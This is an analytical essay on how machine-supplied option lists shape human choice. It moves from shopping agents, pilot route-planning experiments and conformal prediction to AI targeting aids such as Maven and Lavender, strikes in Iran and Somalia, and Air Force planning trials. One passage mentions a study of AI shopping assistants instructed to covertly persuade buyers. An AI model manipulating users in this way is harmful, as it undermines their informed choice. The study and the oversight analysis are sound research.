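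Conlon (2025) separates attention from inference more sharply. He told participants the value of one desirable feature of a good. This greatly increased their attention to that feature, distracted them from other features and raised their demand for the good. It did so even when participants already knew the information and knew that they had received it at random, so they had nothing to infer from it. But the experiment concerned the features of an option in view, and people may respond differently to options that nobody has mentioned.

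People can also narrow their attention when they have no list to trust. *Side effects may include* describes a study in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked football fans how the result of a game would affect their happiness. The fans overestimated the effect, apparently because they overlooked everything else going on in their lives.

To test directly whether people keep to a list because they trust how it was selected, researchers could give two groups the same list, telling one that an expert chose it and the other that a computer drew it at random. If both groups were equally likely to look beyond the list, trust in the selection couldn't be why they kept to it. Neither Legrenzi and colleagues nor Frederick and colleagues ran this comparison. The prescreening experiments do rule out trust in someone else's selection, because the participants made the selection themselves.

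The evidence on effort is mixed because there are two kinds of effort. One is thinking harder about the options in view. Writing down each stereo's advantages and disadvantages didn't make the reminder less effective, and holding a long number in memory didn't make it more effective. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, likewise found that people who thought more about a problem were still substantially affected by its wording. So laziness alone probably doesn't explain why people overlook options that nobody has named.

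The other kind of effort is finding and evaluating something new, and these experiments hardly tested it. A shopper already knows that $300 will buy other things, but a manager who wants an alternative to a heat pump may need months and a team of engineers. The search models suggest that this effort should matter a great deal. The managers Nutt studied often gave time pressure as their reason for taking the first workable idea, though he thought the pressure was often artificial.

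Nutt's cases also suggest a cause that experiments on individuals leave out. After the chief executive accepted the heat pump, nobody in the company was prepared to question it. Nutt thinks subordinates are reluctant to report that a superior's idea isn't working. Some employees may well have thought of a better way to heat a house and had plenty of time to investigate it, but didn't want to be the one to suggest it.

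## Experiments in which a machine supplies the options

People may stay within a chief executive's list of options partly to spare the executive's feelings. Experiments in which software supplies the list remove that reason.

### Shopping aids

In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) tested two aids for online shoppers. Shoppers entered how much each feature mattered to them and the minimum they would accept into a recommendation agent, which then produced a personal list of products. A comparison matrix showed the products they had picked in a table that they could sort by any feature.

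Shoppers who used the agent looked up less product information and seriously considered fewer products, but the ones they considered were better. Seven percent of them chose a dominated product, compared with 35 percent of shoppers who had no help. The matrix also led to smaller and better consideration sets.

So a smaller consideration set doesn't by itself indicate harm. The agent applied the shopper's own requirements to every product in the shop, which few shoppers would have the patience to do. But the measure of quality favors the agent, because researchers can call a tent dominated only on features they have recorded, such as weight and price, and an agent can rank tents only by features of that kind. If nobody has recorded that one tent is unusually easy to put up in the dark, the agent may leave it off the list and the measure won't count the loss. In a later experiment, Gerald Häubl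 and Kyle Murray found that shoppers gave a feature more weight just because the agent included it.

In 2004, Sylvain Senecal and Jacques Nantel reported that shoppers who used recommendations chose the recommended products twice as often as shoppers who received none. Recommendations could have this effect by bringing a product to mind or by persuading shoppers that they would like it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* separates the two in a field experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. Recommendations influenced people more by changing what they believed about a film than by adding it to their consideration sets, particularly among less experienced users. This supports the idea that people treat a place on a list as evidence of quality.

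Some aids enlarge the consideration set. The retail trade magazine EuroShop describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Wharton School in which recommendations increased both the number of product pages people viewed and the number of products they considered. The recommendations told shoppers what other buyers of a product also bought. They added products to a page the shopper had already opened, whereas Häubl and Trifts's agent offered a list that shoppers could use instead of browsing. An aid probably enlarges the set when people use it in addition to their own search and shrinks it when they use it instead.

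Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI assistants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people choose an eBook from a real catalogue with the help of either an AI shopping assistant or a search page, and some of the assistants have instructions to persuade. Afterwards, participants say whether the recommendations seemed biased and, if so, pick the favoured books from those recommended to them during the session. This question can show whether people notice an assistant pushing a book, but not whether they notice that it never mentioned one, which would require knowing the catalogue.

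### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how pilots reroute an airliner around a storm in mid-flight, a decision with more at stake than a shopper's choice of tent. The participants were 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

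Thirty pilots each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten randomly assigned to each version. All three versions displayed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the fuel and time that any route would take. In the sketching version, pilots drew routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The constraints version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. The computer chose that route assuming the pilot would accept no turbulence or rain.

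No pilot had to choose from a presented set. Those with the automatic version received the original route and a suggested one, and the instructions allowed them to take either or develop their own. The experiment therefore tested how a machine's suggestion affects people who are free to ignore it and have the tools to do better.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases. Layton and colleagues recorded which pilots explored more than one class of route in detail, for example by plotting one path north of a storm and another south of it.

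| Pilots who explored more than one class of route | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route from the Portland area to Northbrook. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get routes from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, two drew that route and six stayed farther from the storm.

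The sketchers were more cautious because they had to build the route one leg at a time. North of the storm, they had to decide whether to keep going or turn towards the destination, and they zoomed in to make that choice. They could then see how close the turn would take them to the storm, and several wondered what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, saw that it missed the storm and accepted it. They had the same weather data, but nothing in their task led them to look closely at the turn.

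The computer's route was reasonable, so nobody made a serious mistake in Case 1. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not foreseen that the sketchers would keep further away. They admit that, as designers, they overlooked the uncertainty in this case much as the pilots with the automatic version did.

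The computer's help was useful in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. The computer suggested going north, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could use its routes went that way.

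### The poor suggestion in Case 3

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Layton and colleagues chose it because the computer would suggest a poor route. The program treated forecasts as certain, so when it searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it found one to the east that ran between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are very changeable, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer, but the computer suggested it only if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

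One sketcher, three pilots with the constraints version and four with the automatic version chose the eastern route. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one class of route, compared with five sketchers. "Overreliance" would be a misleading word for what those four did, because it suggests that they accepted the computer's answer without checking it.

Several of them went wrong after noting the eastern suggestion and working out a western route for themselves. They rejected the western route only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. Having no third route in mind, they went back to the eastern one, and they didn't seem to consider how uncertain the weather around it was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

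These pilots had the better route in their consideration sets but eliminated it. The computer's suggestion harmed their decisions mainly because it was the option left after their own alternative failed a test. Telling them to consider more alternatives might not have helped, since they had already considered one. They needed to test both routes against the same risks, including the risk that the forecast was wrong.

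Sketching a route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. One sketcher chose the eastern route on his own through elimination by aspects. He compared only the next leg each time and never asked whether to go east at all. Another sketched a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

### What the small groups can show

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, notes that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight plan, but the counts were only four and one. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time. The difference in Case 1 is much harder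 to attribute to chance. If four of the 30 pilots would always have explored a second class of route, all four would have landed in the sketching group less than 1 percent of the time.

The order of the cases also complicates the comparison. Pilots with the automatic version explored least in Case 1 and most in Cases 3 and 4. The search models could explain this, because the suggestion in Case 1 saved time and fuel compared with the original plan, and people have less reason to look further when the option they have looks good. But every pilot took the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version may have explored more in later cases because they had become better at using its tools.

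In Case 4, the suggestion had no clear effect. A single storm near Dallas blocked the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans, and pilots could easily see the ways around it. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route the computer suggested, as did five in each of the other groups. Ten of the 30 pilots went south to stay clear of the storm, which was moving north-east. They thought this was worth the extra flying time and fuel, which were only three minutes and about 2 percent. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer mattered less here because there were far fewer routes to choose from.

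*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then considered the dispatchers and pilots together. "Brittleness" is their word for a program's tendency to fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. They conclude that a suggestion can weaken this safeguard if it comes early in the person's thinking, because it affects how the person assesses the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. The dispatcher results show that the effect isn't limited to pilots, but they add little evidence about other kinds of problem because the dispatchers worked on the same cases.

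Layton and colleagues thought it might help if the computer offered several routes, such as the best one on each side of a storm, because the pilot would have to look at the data to choose between them. But they warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and fail to notice a better one the computer had missed. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the automatic version suggested only one route. Zhang et al. (2024) point out in *Beyond Recommendations* that many AI systems for high-stakes work such as aviation still give a finished recommendation without addressing the rest of the decision process.

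### Simulated command posts

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman varied how many options a machine showed. Eighteen people took part in a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, in which they matched enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. An information aid gave facts about the possible pairings, and participants had to work out which was best. Of the three decision aids, one listed all the pairings in order of priority, another showed only the top three, and the last showed a single recommendation. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

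Reliable aids made people faster than they were unaided. When the aids were wrong, people made less accurate decisions. At 80 percent reliability, all three decision aids reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. At 60 percent, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

The full list included every option, so a missing option can't explain why it misled people. They apparently gave too much weight to the machine's priority ranking. A short list may also omit the right pairing, and anyone who wants to find it then has to go back to the map and the raw data.

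The difference between the two kinds of aid appeared when the aids were more reliable, which is plausible because people have less reason to check an aid that is usually right. At 80 percent reliability, a thorough check would reveal an error only one time in five, compared with two times in five at 60 percent. A person who checks less often as reliability rises may be using their time sensibly, but will catch a smaller proportion of the errors that remain.

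People also have less time to check when they are supervising several things at once. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening. This suggests that beyond some workload operators can't do much else, but it doesn't show that busy operators are more likely to stay within a list, because the experiment didn't vary the list of options.

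Cummings had earlier described "automation bias" as a tendency to disregard or not look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution that people accept as correct. This may describe some of the people who followed a wrong recommendation in the sensor-to-shooter task, but it is a poor description of the pilots in Case 3 who looked for an alternative, found a better one and then persuaded themselves not to choose it.

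### When confining people to the list helps

People who are free to look beyond a machine's list can reject a good list and make a bad choice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes systems without this freedom, in which a computer narrows the possible answers to a few and the person must pick one of those. In earlier classification experiments, people who used such systems were more accurate than either people or the computer alone.

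A simple formula shows why this can work. Let *c* be the list's coverage, *a* the probability that a person picks the right option when it is on the list, and *r* the probability that they find it when it isn't. Then

P(right) = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Confining people to the list reduces *r* to zero, because they can't choose anything else. But it can raise *a*, because they can no longer reject the right option in favour of something off the list. Suppose *a* is 86 percent for people free to leave the list and 90 percent for people confined to it, and that people free to leave the list find a missing option 40 percent of the time.

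| Coverage | Right when free to leave the list | Right when confined to it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| 95% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| 99% | 85.5% | 89.1% |

With these figures, confining people to the listed options gives better results only when coverage is above about 91 percent. The threshold would be higher if people were better at finding missing options, and lower if they abandoned good lists more often.

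In a 2024 experiment with 2,751 participants, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez found that people who had to choose from the computer's set did better than people who could also choose something outside it. Applying this result elsewhere requires knowing the list's coverage, which is how often it contains the correct answer. The researchers used a method that can guarantee coverage under certain conditions.

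### How conformal prediction guarantees coverage

The method is called conformal prediction, and the list it produces is a prediction set. Suppose a program has to name the animal in a photograph. It gives each possible name a probability, but nobody knows how far to trust those figures. The designers therefore collect *n* photographs that the program hasn't trained on and for which they know the right answer. For each one, they calculate a score:

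score = 1 − the probability that the program gave to the right answer

A high score means that the right answer surprised the program. The designers arrange the scores from lowest to highest and choose a cutoff. If they want the set to miss the right answer at most a fraction *α* of the time, the cutoff is the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

For a new photograph, the set then includes every name whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

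With 99 test photographs and *α* at 0.1, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The program then lists every name to which it gives a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives a new photograph a probability of 0.6 of being a dog, 0.25 of being a wolf and 0.1 of being a fox, the set will contain the dog and the wolf. A clear photograph might produce one name, and a blurred photograph might produce five.

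The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. A bad program still achieves this coverage, but only with large sets, which don't help the person choosing if they include nearly every option.

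### When the guarantee fails

The argument depends on the new case being like the test cases. If the designers test the program on photographs taken in summer and people use it in winter, the program may rate the right answer as unlikely more often than before, and coverage may fall without anyone noticing. The same can happen if people consult the program only about difficult photographs, or if someone deliberately changes what appears in them.

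Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage. Suppose nine in ten photographs show common animals, and the set contains the right answer for 99 percent of those. It could contain the right answer for only 9 percent of the remaining photographs, which show rare animals, and overall coverage would still be 90 percent. A person confined to the set would then nearly always be wrong about rare animals. Designers can reduce this problem by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but they have to know which groups matter and have enough test cases from each.

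The 90 percent figure is also an average over random choices of test cases. With 99 test cases, a particular program's true coverage will typically differ from 90 percent by about three percentage points. Coverage is more predictable with more test cases.

More basically, the method can only choose among answers that the program already has. If the photograph shows an animal that isn't among its possible names, no cutoff will put the right name in the set. The designers also need test cases with known right answers, which exist for photographs of animals but not for routes around a storm. The pilots in Case 4 disagreed about the best route even when they saw the same data, because some cared more about fuel and others about keeping their distance. Conformal prediction's guarantee that a set contains the right label therefore extends to the best option only if someone has already identified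 the best option in many similar cases.

### A wildfire game

In 2025, Straitouri and colleagues studied a different kind of task, in which each decision affected the next and no one had a record of right answers. They recruited 1,600 people to play ten rounds each of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the remaining fires might then spread to neighbouring tiles. The aim was to save as many tiles as possible.

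An AI agent, trained to play the game, gave every burning tile a score for how useful it would be to put out. The system rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst 0, and let the player choose only tiles within a distance *ε* of the best. If four tiles scored 1, 0.94, 0.82 and 0, an *ε* of 0.1 would leave the player the first two and an *ε* of 0.2 the first three. (The system also gave a small random boost to the scores of all but the best tile, which makes a good *ε* easier to find.)

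Setting *ε* to 0 leaves the player only the AI's first choice, while setting it to 1 leaves every burning tile. The best setting therefore does at least as well on average as the better of the AI and the unaided player. That setting was about 0.1, and players using it scored 29.65 percent better than players without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI.

The scoring in effect counts the tiles lost to fire. If an unaided player lost 100 tiles over several games, a player with the system would lose about 70, and the AI alone would lose about 72. Letting the AI play alone would therefore have achieved nearly all the improvement over unaided players. The players' choices added a small but statistically significant improvement.

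Finding the right *ε* also took a lot of play. Straitouri and colleagues developed a procedure that tries values across the whole range, discards those that do badly and looks more closely around those that do well. They prove that, with high probability, the shortfall from the best setting shrinks at least in proportion to

*n*^(−1/(*d* + *β*))

where *n* is the number of games, *d* reflects how hard it is to tell good settings from the best one, and *β* controls how often the procedure repeats each test. They used a *β* of 2. If *d* is 1, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes eight times as many games. That is feasible for a short game with a clear score, but much less so for decisions that people make rarely or whose results they never learn.

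Straitouri and colleagues accept that a single toy game may not represent real decisions, and that high-stakes uses would have to consider safety and fairness as well as the average score. The game is also unusually favourable to a machine-made list, because every possible action was on the board, the AI had learned to score all of them, and the players could still see the tiles they weren't allowed to choose. In Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment, the computer evaluated the options wrongly. Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version rejected its suggestion and flew another route, which they could not have done if the program had confined them to its list.

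## What AI targeting aids show and what they leave out

Unlike the players in the wildfire game, someone using a targeting aid sees only the options left after several rounds of narrowing. Software does much of this narrowing before anyone looks at the screen.

The best-documented aid is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The system has roughly 80,000 users, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington research institute CSIS.

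### From sensor to screen

Maven takes in data, marks objects of interest, helps staff turn some of them into target nominations, and suggests what to strike them with. The table lists what each step can leave out. Public descriptions of Maven cover what appears on the screen much better than what is missing from it, so parts of the last column are inferred.

| Step | What drops out | Whether the reviewer can tell |
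|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Anything no sensor recorded, and reports in systems Maven can't read | Partly, since users can see which feeds are on |
| Detection | Objects that score below the cut-off, and kinds of object the model doesn't know | Only by going back to the images |
| Nomination and ranking | Detections nobody nominates and, in practice, targets far down the list | Yes, if the display keeps them |
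| Pairing with a weapon | Aircraft or weapons the software ranks low, and any plan that uses no weapon | Perhaps for the weapons, but not for the other plans |
| Human review | Nominations the reviewer rejects | Yes, though the commander may not know |

In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources, according to CSIS. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that users can select and deselect types of data. A user can therefore notice that a satellite feed is off, but the map doesn't show that a report is missing when the report is in a database with no link to Maven.

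Computer-vision models then search the images for objects they were trained to recognise, and Maven puts a yellow box around each one they find. Detectors of this kind typically give every possible object a confidence score, and the software shows only those above a cut-off. CSIS doesn't say what Maven's cut-off is or whether users can change it.

Suppose a day's drone video shows 50 missile launchers among thousands of other vehicles. With a high confidence cut-off, the software draws boxes around 40 launchers and 10 lorries. An analyst who checks every box can reject the lorries but won't see the 10 launchers left unmarked. With a lower cut-off, the software might mark 48 launchers and 200 lorries, so it would miss fewer launchers but give the analyst far more boxes to check. At either setting, checking the boxes catches only the objects the software wrongly included. To find the launchers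 it missed, the analyst has to watch the video, but the military bought the software because nobody had time to do that.

A cut-off is also only as reliable as the scores it is applied to. In *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn that image classifiers can report high confidence when they are wrong. A model trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert.

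In the Pentagon's demonstration, a detection becomes a nomination when a person picks it and clicks to move it into a "targeting workflow". Software may also rank the candidates, and errors in the ranking can be hard to see from the list. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easier to confirm.

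Next, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike. The user can compare them by features such as time to strike, distance and fuel. As with the online shopping agent that could rank tents only by recorded features, an advantage that isn't recorded may not affect the choice. One plan might give the people next door time to leave, but a table of times and distances wouldn't show that. A plan to keep watching the building has no weapon to rank, so it isn't included in the comparison.

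Human review comes last and can be brief. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that the steps can run automatically until the operator only has to approve a target. In trials, a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet.

In exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller cell also has fewer people who could tell a commander what they had passed over.

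### A queue, a ranked list or a menu

The reviewer at the end of this process might see a queue of single nominations, a ranked list of targets or a menu of courses of action. These displays differ in whether they can include a non-strike option.

In a queue, the reviewer accepts or rejects one nomination at a time. The most detailed public account of such a display is +972 Magazine's April 2024 report on Lavender, an Israeli system. The Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The sources said the number of people marked depended on where officers set the threshold and reached as many as 37,000. They also said some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man.

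The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it said recommends buildings and other structures for an analyst to check. Neither side has published the screens that reviewers saw, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers had any choice besides yes and no.

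If reviewers could only approve or reject a nomination, rejecting it was the only way to avoid a strike. But a rejection doesn't specify what to do instead, so the reviewer would have to think of an alternative and pursue it through some other channel. Designers could easily add a "keep watching" button, but neither account mentions one.

A ranked list lets the reviewer compare targets with each other. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how US staff plan air strikes over a 72-hour cycle, routinely handling hundreds of targets. Staff develop and nominate targets between 60 and 36 hours before the aircraft fly, mostly in spreadsheets and slides, to produce a single prioritised list. After that the list is hard to change, because one new target can mean reassigning aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers throughout the plan.

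Each row on this list is a target, so there is no row for a plan to do something else. Staff can take a target off the list, and may put it on the no-strike list, but the next reader can't tell from its absence why they removed it. The next reader may not even see the removal, because different headquarters often keep separate copies of the spreadsheet. Someone working from an old copy can send aircraft to a place that colleagues have already moved to the no-strike list.

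Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an AI system, which doesn't exist yet, that would keep one current copy for everyone and rework the flight plan in minutes. That would fix the stale copies, and a commander could change the list much later in the cycle. It wouldn't change what a row can hold. (NATO's broad definition of a target does leave some room here, because a row could name something that forces intend to affect without attacking it.)

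Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a more detailed version, in which each target comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. These details would help a reviewer reject a bad nomination but provide little information about what to do instead.

Of these displays, only a menu of courses of action can present a non-strike option on equal terms with a strike. Whether it does depends largely on what the user asks. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, an analyst picks a target and requests strike options, and the system pairs aircraft and other platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the system offers another strike with a larger blast radius. The officers then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. They could also let the target leave and follow it, but the menu doesn't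 include that option because no one requested it.

Maven seems to present the choice in a similar way. In the Pentagon's demonstration, the course-of-action step comes after someone has nominated a target, so the menu probably consists of ways to hit it. But the software doesn't have to work in that order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an aid for a senior commander that would point out unusual behaviour by an adversary and suggest how to reduce the risk or deter the adversary. A menu that starts from such a problem could include many plans that involve no strike.

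### What is public about the screens

Most of the US military's statements concern speed and responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands its forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". This leaves open which options they choose from. The Pentagon has also shown Maven in public, and CSIS has read unpublished Palantir documents that list Maven's main functions, including target management and AI-enabled planning. Demonstrations are good evidence of what the software can do, but weaker evidence of what a tired officer sees during a campaign, because presenters want the system to look good.

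Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. The models can also look for patterns over time among thousands of detections, which could bring back into consideration some objects that meant little in a single image.

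CSIS and CSET both omit several of the facts that matter most for coverage: how Maven weights its rankings, how many options a commander usually sees, whether low-scoring candidates remain accessible, and whether a non-strike option ever appears unprompted. The answers may vary, because users of systems like Maven can build their own displays and workflows, so two headquarters with the same software could see quite different lists.

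### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a number CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month. An opinion piece, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), reports 13,500 US strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven.

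A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, and staff may have prepared many of the targets months or years earlier, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

Accounts of what the software contributed differ. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers and doesn't directly create targets. These last two accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest that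 an officer then approves could count as a suggested target or as a lead. The public evidence doesn't show how much officers did between receiving a point of interest and approving it as a target.

On the first day, an air strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Klare writes that the strike killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. US officials said a military investigation had found the United States responsible. Years earlier, the military had classified the building as part of a naval facility.

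The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

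In this account, the reviewers could not see what was missing. Sources who spoke to CNN describe a different failure. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since an alert can warn that an entry is old without revealing that the building is now a school. Linking the databases would have helped reviewers see what was missing, but it would not have stopped officials from ignoring the alerts.

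AI's role in the strike is still disputed. The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US command for the region meanwhile tightened its procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence. Such checks can remove a school from a target list but aren't designed to add a plan that nobody proposed.

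Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. If he is right, the number of targets has become a measure of performance, and options other than a strike don't increase that number.

### Somalia and what casualty figures can't show

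Maven was in use long before the war in Iran. Its detection software reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, which Shabibi draws on in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the software arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

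| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase in deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the rest.

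Maven may have contributed to both, but so may other changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules for strikes applied. The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers can't compare them with strikes that didn't. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a weaker claim than saying Maven increased it.

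Civilian death totals don't show how well the software presented options. Deaths could rise because detection software misclassified farmers as fighters, because commanders accepted more risk, or because they never considered capturing a target instead of attacking. The totals would look the same in each case. A fall in deaths wouldn't prove that the display was good either. To test the display, researchers would have to know what was on the screen and what else the commander could have done.

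### When a machine adds options

A machine can also add something to the list that people would have missed. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm.

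The software widened the set of candidates that night, and if the survivor's account is true, the result was disastrous. Nobody would have attacked the vehicle if nobody had noticed it. In other cases, the extra detection would reveal an ambush, or an ambulance that a strike would otherwise have hit.

The argument that machines widen the consideration set is strongest where people would otherwise look at almost none of the imagery. A detector that missed a fifth of the launchers would still find far more than analysts who never looked at the images. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock, and no one ever watched the footage. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

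The US Air Force has tested whether machines can also widen the set of plans. In a 2025 series of experiments called DASH, software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military staff. The Air Force claimed that the tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

The second experiment, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that machines generated 30 times more options than people did on their own. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. These solutions were about as accurate as those of the human teams.

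A general on the project gave a more guarded account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the machines produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the machines' plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

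His remarks are compatible with the official result if the human plans had flaws too. The Department of War reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If errors are independent, at 70 percent all three plans on a menu would be valid only about a third of the time. Someone has to find the bad plans, and an expert needs more time to find a subtle error than the machine needed to produce the plan.

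In the third experiment, in September, the tools did much better. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results.

| Third experiment | Military staff | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

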